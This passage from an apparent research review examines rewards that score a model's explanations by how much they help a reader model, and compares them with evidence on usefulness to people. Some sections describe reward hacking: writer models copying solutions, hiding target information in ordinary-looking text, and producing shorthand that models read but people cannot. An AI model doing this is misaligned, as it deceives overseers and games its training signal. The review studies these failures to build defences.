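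To preserve quality, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model may have to be so strong that the model learns almost nothing. When Yoon and colleagues raised it enough to keep quality at its original 3.98, the share of constraints met rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%. Milder penalties can fail altogether, as when Cetin and colleagues' writer model learned to copy the solution.

Yoon and colleagues got a better balance by setting lower and upper limits on the likelihood. Before training, they have the model answer each request with and without the constraints, and use the two likelihoods as the limits. A response between the limits gets a fixed bonus if it meets any constraint, and one above the upper limit gets no reward. The last row of the table shows the results. Without the upper limit, quality fell to 3.51 and length rose to 780 tokens. A similar upper limit could suit an information-gain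 reward, since a good explanation only has to be about as likely as ordinary prose.

Fluent text can still be dishonest. A writer could also hide information about the target in ordinary-looking text, where a fluency score wouldn't reveal it and a casual human reader wouldn't notice it.

### Paraphrasing before the reader sees the text

Another proposal is to have a separate model rewrite the text before the reader sees it. If the gain depends on odd tokens or an accidental association with one word, rewording should remove that gain. Melamed and colleagues mention paraphrasing as a defence but don't test it. The nearest evidence comes from the peer-review score GEM, which resists manipulation, perhaps partly because of its rewriting step.

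Paraphrasing should filter out codes that only one reader model understands, but the transfer results suggest that it may let through codes that models share. A capable model can recover the meaning of some text that people can't read, so a paraphrasing model might translate such text into clear English for the reader, and the writer would earn a high reward for unreadable text.

Giving people the paraphrase instead of the original would avoid this problem, because they would read the text that earned the reward. False claims would remain, because a faithful paraphrase preserves them. It also requires generating a second text for every sample, which removes some of the reward's efficiency advantage.

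### Averaging over several readers

Averaging the reward over many readers reduces the effect of any one reader's quirks. With five readers, a phrase that exploits a quirk in one to lower its loss by 3 bits, and doesn't affect the others, earns 0.6 bits. If all five share the quirk, the phrase still earns 3 bits.

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, proposed measuring explanations by their average benefit across a distribution of student models. In practice, they used a small set of models that differed in size, design and way of learning. The students learned to imitate a teacher model with the help of its explanations, mostly highlighted words, and then predicted its outputs without them. The rankings of the explanation methods were moderately to highly similar across students.

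That is encouraging for evaluation, but Pruthi and colleagues didn't train a writer against their students. They also allowed only explanations in forms that people can understand, partly because a teacher could otherwise pass on all its weights as a "perfect" explanation. So the experiment doesn't show that a varied panel would keep a writer's text readable on its own.

The search in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* selected strings by how well several models could translate them back, and the winning strings still looked like noise to people. Agreement among models therefore doesn't rule out unnatural text. The search was looking for such text, though, so it doesn't show that a panel would favour it over plain English. Shen and colleagues tested BOW with other readers, but each writer had only one reader, so those tests don't settle the matter.

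### Stronger readers and held-out readers

The best evidence on stronger evaluators comes from graders, which decide whether a response meets written criteria, rather than from reader loss. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. One grader provided the reward, and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the same answers for evaluation only.

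At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had newly accepted and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. This share shows how much of the apparent progress came from the grader's errors.

| Training grader | Agreement with panel before training, medical / science (%) | Newly accepted but rejected by panel, medical (%) | Same, science (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
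| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 / 75.8 | Rose from 39 to 65 | Rose from 63 to 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 / 92.1 | 15 to 21, no upward trend | 19 to 28, no upward trend |

Agreement of 83% on ordinary answers did not make the weak grader reliable, because training pushed the model towards cases where that grader was wrong. The stronger grader made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, but far less often. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end.

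A stronger grader couldn't make up for what the criteria left out. Judges who saw the answers without the criteria preferred the untrained model even to the one trained with the stronger grader. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. An information-gain reward is open to the same problem, because it measures only how well the reader predicts the target.

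These results may not carry over directly to reader loss. A stronger reader probably has fewer errors to exploit, but it also predicts the target text better unaided, so a useful explanation may lower its loss by less. If it is also better at processing compressed or garbled text, the reward favours clear writing less. A weaker reader could sometimes be the better test of plain language, as when Viteri and colleagues found that reasoning trained on Llama also helped GPT-2.

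Held-out readers are most useful as a warning. If the training reader's loss keeps falling while the held-out readers' loss levels off or rises, the writer is probably exploiting its reader. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no panel. They have the model write answers with the criteria in its prompt, then measure how much less likely those answers are without the criteria. This gap is the information gain of the criteria, with the model as its own reader. It followed the panel's scores closely in all four runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's best score.

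If a trainer repeatedly uses held-out readers to choose between writers, those readers stop being independent, because the choice then favours text that suits them too. Even with fresh models, passing the test shows only that the benefit isn't limited to the training reader. The shorthand that Zhu and colleagues studied would do well on such a test, although it was harder for the students to use than ordinary text.

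## Whether text that helps a model helps people

In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, students answered fewer questions correctly from a shorthand that language models read easily, so trying a text on more models can't replace trying it on people. But a text can help people in different ways. They may like it or find it natural, predict something from it, or do a task better with it, and one of these can happen without the others. A fluent explanation of a wrong answer can please readers while misleading them, and an accurate account of how a model behaves may not help anyone do the model's task.

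Many evaluations measure only what people like. Annotators for BOW and VR-CLI picked the descriptions or chapters they thought were better, and ratings of summaries are also opinions.

### Highlights that people find natural

In *Learning to Scaffold*, Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022) optimised explanations to help a student model, then compared them with explanations made by people. The explanations were highlights rather than prose. Each highlight gives a weight to every word of a text, or every patch of an image, to show what mattered to a classifier. For film reviews, the classifier decides whether each one is positive or negative. The explainer builds its highlights from the classifier's 48 attention heads, components that each weight the words differently. It can adjust only how much each head counts.

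Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the student learns to reproduce the classifier's predictions while matching its own highlights to the explainer's. The second step adjusts the explainer to lower the student's loss on examples without highlights. As in an information-gain reward, the signal comes from another model's loss, but here the student learns from the explanations beforehand instead of reading them when it makes a prediction.

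With 500 training reviews, students agreed with the classifier on 91.5% of new reviews. Agreement was 81.7% for students without highlights and 84.8% for students given highlights from the best of five standard methods.

The researchers then compared the highlights with words that people had marked as reasons in another set of film reviews. Their score is the chance that a marked word gets more weight than an unmarked one, so random highlights score 0.5. The optimised highlights scored 0.73, and a plain average of the same attention heads scored 0.68. For images, three volunteers ranked four kinds of highlights by how well they matched the way they would explain a similar decision themselves, and the optimised ones came first. In a third task, finding translation errors, the optimised highlights matched people's about as well as those from the best standard method.

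Optimising for a student therefore made the highlights more natural in two of the three tasks, without any human labels. That may depend on the explainer's limited freedom, since applying the same 48 weights to every review leaves little room for a private code. Fernandes and colleagues mention that some earlier explainers, trained directly on how well others could predict the classifier, sometimes revealed the label by highlighting only punctuation or common function words. A model that writes prose has far more ways to do this. The volunteers also only judged the highlights, so the study doesn't show that the highlights help people do anything better.

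### Predicting a model's other answers

An explanation of one answer should help people predict how the model will answer related questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one example, GPT-4 agreed that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca and explained that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork for religious reasons. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it gave the opposite answer. The explanation is sensible and factually correct, but it would mislead a reader about how the model behaves.

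For each explanation, language models wrote up to ten follow-up questions. Three annotators judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. They had to follow the explanation even if it was wrong, and use common sense only for what it left out. An explanation's precision is the share of usable follow-up questions on which the model's answer matched the one people inferred. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Reasoning written before the answer was no more precise overall than explanations written afterwards.

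Nobody predicted the answers without an explanation, so these figures don't measure gains. The two models answered about three-quarters of the original questions correctly, so a person who just worked out the right answer to each follow-up question might also have predicted the models' answers fairly well. One comparison does show that the content of the explanations affected people's predictions. When the researchers made the models justify the answer they had rejected, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

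Annotators also rated how plausible (factual and coherent) each explanation was. Among four explanations of the same question, plausibility and precision correlated at only 0.012. Chen and colleagues argue that noise can't explain this, because different annotators' plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388. However, each precision score is based on only about six usable follow-up questions, so precision is noisy too, and the true correlation could be somewhat higher. Even so, the result gives little reason to expect that rewarding explanations for plausibility will make them better guides to a model's behaviour.

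Chen and colleagues suggest rewarding predictions directly instead, by training on precision scores computed with a language model in place of the annotators. GPT-4's inferences agreed with people's about as well as people agreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4 scored 0.486 with people on StrategyQA, compared with 0.504 between people and 0.339 for GPT-3.5 with people.

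GPT-4 and the annotators were both told to reason from the explanation. The reader in an information-gain reward usually has no such instructions and can use other information to predict the target. Agreement on ordinary explanations also doesn't guarantee agreement after training, as Mahmoud and colleagues found with their weaker grader.

### Answering questions with a rationale

Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, tested whether people answer questions better after reading a language model's rationale. Crowd workers answered a question, read a rationale from one of three models, and answered again. Five people did this for each question, and the researchers took the majority answer. They called a rationale useful if it turned a wrong answer into a right one, and not useful if the answer was wrong after reading. If the answer was right both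 times, they classed the rationale as "unsure", because it might have made no difference.

On StrategyQA, only 17.8% of the rationales were useful, and 35.0% were not useful. On OBQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, only 15.3% were useful, and 54.9% were not useful. The table gives the StrategyQA percentages for each model. The last row shows a version of T5-Large trained to write more helpful rationales.

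| Writer | Useful | Not useful | Right both times | Writer's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 20.3 | 25.8 | 53.9 | 60.0 |
| T5-3B | 18.1 | 35.2 | 46.7 | 56.7 |
| T5-Large | 15.1 | 44.1 | 40.8 | 67.0 |
| T5-Large, after training | 17.0 | 40.2 | 42.8 | 65.1 |

These shares don't show whether the rationales raised people's accuracy overall. The "not useful" group combines people who were wrong all along with people whom the rationale misled. If 17.8% of answers changed from wrong to right, fewer than 17.8% must have changed from right to wrong for accuracy to rise. There was also no control group that answered twice without a rationale, so some people may have corrected themselves just by thinking again.

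Useful rationales were not always true. One placed the start of the Harlem Renaissance in the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early, but still led people to the right answer, that Al Capone could have read works from the period.

Simple measures computed from the models hardly predicted which rationales would be useful. Knowing whether the model had answered the question correctly removed only 3.5% of the uncertainty about a rationale's category on StrategyQA, and 2.2% on OBQA. T5-Large gave the most correct answers on StrategyQA, but its rationales left people with a wrong answer most often. Similarity to a human-written rationale also predicted usefulness poorly. People rated the rationales on eight qualities, such as grammar, factual validity and whether they added new information, but no single quality or pair was a sufficient indicator of usefulness.

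A better predictor of whether a rationale helped people was how well they answered related questions with it. Some of these questions reworded the original, some changed it so the answer flipped, and some required similar reasoning about something else. Rationales that had helped people with the original question tended to help with these too, while unhelpful ones often misled people.

Joshi and colleagues therefore built an automatic score, GEN-U, in which small language models answer the related questions in place of people. Each related question scores −1 if the model is wrong with the rationale, 1 if it is right only with the rationale, and 0 if it is right with or without it. The rationale's score is the most common value among its roughly six related questions. GEN-U removed about 23% of the uncertainty about a rationale's usefulness to people, while the model's own correctness removed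 3.5%. The researchers still consider 23% low.

Like an information-gain reward, GEN-U compares how a model performs with and without the text, but it counts correct answers instead of measuring loss. It also uses new questions, which makes it harder for a text to score well by stating the answer.

The researchers then trained T5-Large with GEN-U and repeated the test with people. The share of useful rationales rose from 15.1% to 17.0%, and the share that were not useful fell from 44.1% to 40.2%. On a test set of about 460 questions, that is nine more useful rationales and 18 fewer that were not useful, which could be due to chance. GPT-3 did much better than the trained model on both measures, so the choice of model mattered more than the reward. All these models were far weaker than current ones, whose rationales might help people more often.

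Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which people made a wider range of decisions with AI advice. It found that adding explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

### Reading times and the size of the reader

Reading times offer a more direct comparison between model and human readers. People tend to spend longer on words they find hard to predict. A model's loss on a word, called surprisal, measures how hard that word was for the model to predict. If a model's surprisal predicts reading times well, its expectations resemble people's in at least one respect.

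In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) found that larger models, which predict text better, are less useful for predicting how long people take to read it. They compared 17 models from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters. In one dataset, 181 people read stories word by word, and in the other, an eye-tracker followed 10 people reading newspaper editorials. Oh and Schuler predicted reading times from simple features such as word length, then measured how much adding a model's surprisal improved the prediction. In every family and on both datasets, surprisal from the smallest model improved the prediction most, and the improvement shrank as the models grew.

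The mismatch was greatest for names, other nouns and adjectives. On these words, the largest models' surprisal was typically more than 2 bits lower than the smallest models', a larger gap than on the text as a whole. After "Elvis", for example, a large model gives "Presley" a probability close to 1, but people still spend extra time on a famous name, apparently because it brings other associations to mind. Oh and Schuler suggest that large models have learned about such words from far more text than any person reads.

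Later work supports this explanation. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) found that most models of modern size fitted reading times best after about two billion training tokens, after which their predictions diverged from people's expectations. Hatamizadeh and colleagues started with a 12-billion-parameter model already trained on almost 10,000 times as much text. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (2024) traces the effect mainly to rare words, which larger models predict too accurately. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) finds the same pattern in brain scans.

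Two replies limit how far these results apply to large models. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* that earlier studies used only a model's final output. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the researchers converted the state of each layer into next-word probabilities. The inner layers of large models fitted human data at least as well as small models did.

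Which layers fit best also depended on the reading task. When people read stories at their own pace, the first fifth of the layers fit better (23.6) than the last fifth (7.1). In another experiment with the same stories, people had to choose the plausible next word from two options, which takes longer and requires fuller processing. There the last fifth fit far better (31.8, compared with 1.6 for the first fifth). The model's final output, which an information-gain reward uses, may therefore be closer to careful reading than ordinary reading times suggest.

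*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) argues that reading times mostly reflect simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it. In eye-tracking data from 470 people, these statistics correlated more strongly with reading times than statistics on longer sequences did. Language models also tended to fit reading times best at the point in training when their predictions most resembled these simple statistics. People's eyes usually leave a word within a quarter of a second, which Michaelov and Levy consider too early for the full meaning of the preceding text to have much influence.

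If they are right, a model could fit reading times well and still predict poorly whether people follow an argument. The reading-time studies also measure surprisal, while an information-gain reward depends on how much a text changes surprisal. The pattern may also differ between kinds of writing. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), a study of Chinese, stresses the need to test models on varied material.

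The largest model available to a trainer isn't necessarily the most humanlike reader. If the intended audience lacks specialist knowledge, a smaller model, or one trained on less text, is worth trying because it is less likely to know the rare names and terms that an explanation should introduce. But Oh also found that a model needs a certain capacity to match people's expectations, and a very small model may fail to follow reasoning that a person could. A safer approach is to compare several reader models on texts whose effect on people is known, and choose the one whose gains best match people's.

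### Three differences between model and human readers

The same text can affect a model and a person differently. For example, a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, has a headache. The target is the advice to take acetaminophen, and the main alternative is ibuprofen. The writer could explain that warfarin slows clotting and that ibuprofen would add to the risk of bleeding.

A reader model may already predict the right answer without an explanation. Suppose the choice is between two drugs, and the model gives the correct one, acetaminophen, a probability of 95% without the explanation and 97% with it. The reward for the explanation is then 0.03 bits. A person who knows neither drug might go from 50% to 95%, a gain of 0.93 bits. The reward therefore gives the writer almost no reason to include the explanation this person needs most.

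Models can also use denser text than most people can. The note "warf + NSAID → bleed ↑, use APAP" contains the same advice, and a model trained on many clinical notes may predict the target from it as well as from a full explanation. Most patients couldn't understand the note. If the reward penalizes length, the note scores higher than the explanation.

Models and people are also sensitive to different wording. Acetaminophen is called paracetamol in Britain. Suppose the reader model gives the target word "acetaminophen" a probability of 60% if the explanation uses that name, but 30% if it says "paracetamol". Using "acetaminophen" then raises the reward by one bit, even though the medical content is the same, and a British patient might understand only "paracetamol". Scoring a choice between the two drugs, instead of the exact word, would remove this difference.

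### What a direct test would need

To find out whether information gain predicts usefulness to people, researchers would have to measure a reader model's gain on each text, then randomly assign people to do a task with or without the same text. Guo and colleagues define the effect on people as the difference in average performance between two such groups. The group without the text should have the same context and time to think as the other group.

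People could also state probabilities, which would put their results on the same scale as the reader's:

human gain = average log h(target), with text − average log h(target), without text

Here h is the probability a person gives the target. Someone who gives it 0% would make the average infinite, so the researchers would need to set a minimum, such as 1%. They should also record people's decisions, since a gain in bits doesn't always change a decision.

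The texts must differ in how much they help the reader model. The comparison should include several texts for each context, because reinforcement learning chooses between texts for the same context. It should also include texts from before and after training, in case the writer has learned to exploit the reader model. Related questions, like those Joshi and colleagues used, would show whether people had learned more than the answer to one question.

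People must also have room to improve, so Guo and colleagues recommend first measuring how well they do without explanations. In the hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people were poor at spotting deception without help, and seeing two similar reviews raised their accuracy by 8 percentage points.

Detecting a small effect requires many answers. For example, detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 65% takes about 1,500 independent answers in each group, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Comparing several texts for each context would take more.

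Joshi and colleagues come closest to running this test on a trained writer. They trained it on a score from model readers and then had people answer questions, but the score wasn't based on loss, and the study lacked a control group that answered without a rationale. Gurung and Lapata measured information gain but asked people only which chapter they preferred. Mills and colleagues tested ready-made explanations that did not clearly help either GPT-4 or people, so their results can't show whether explanations that help a model more also help people more. The before-and-after comparison in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* could be adapted to test explanations from a writer trained on information gain.
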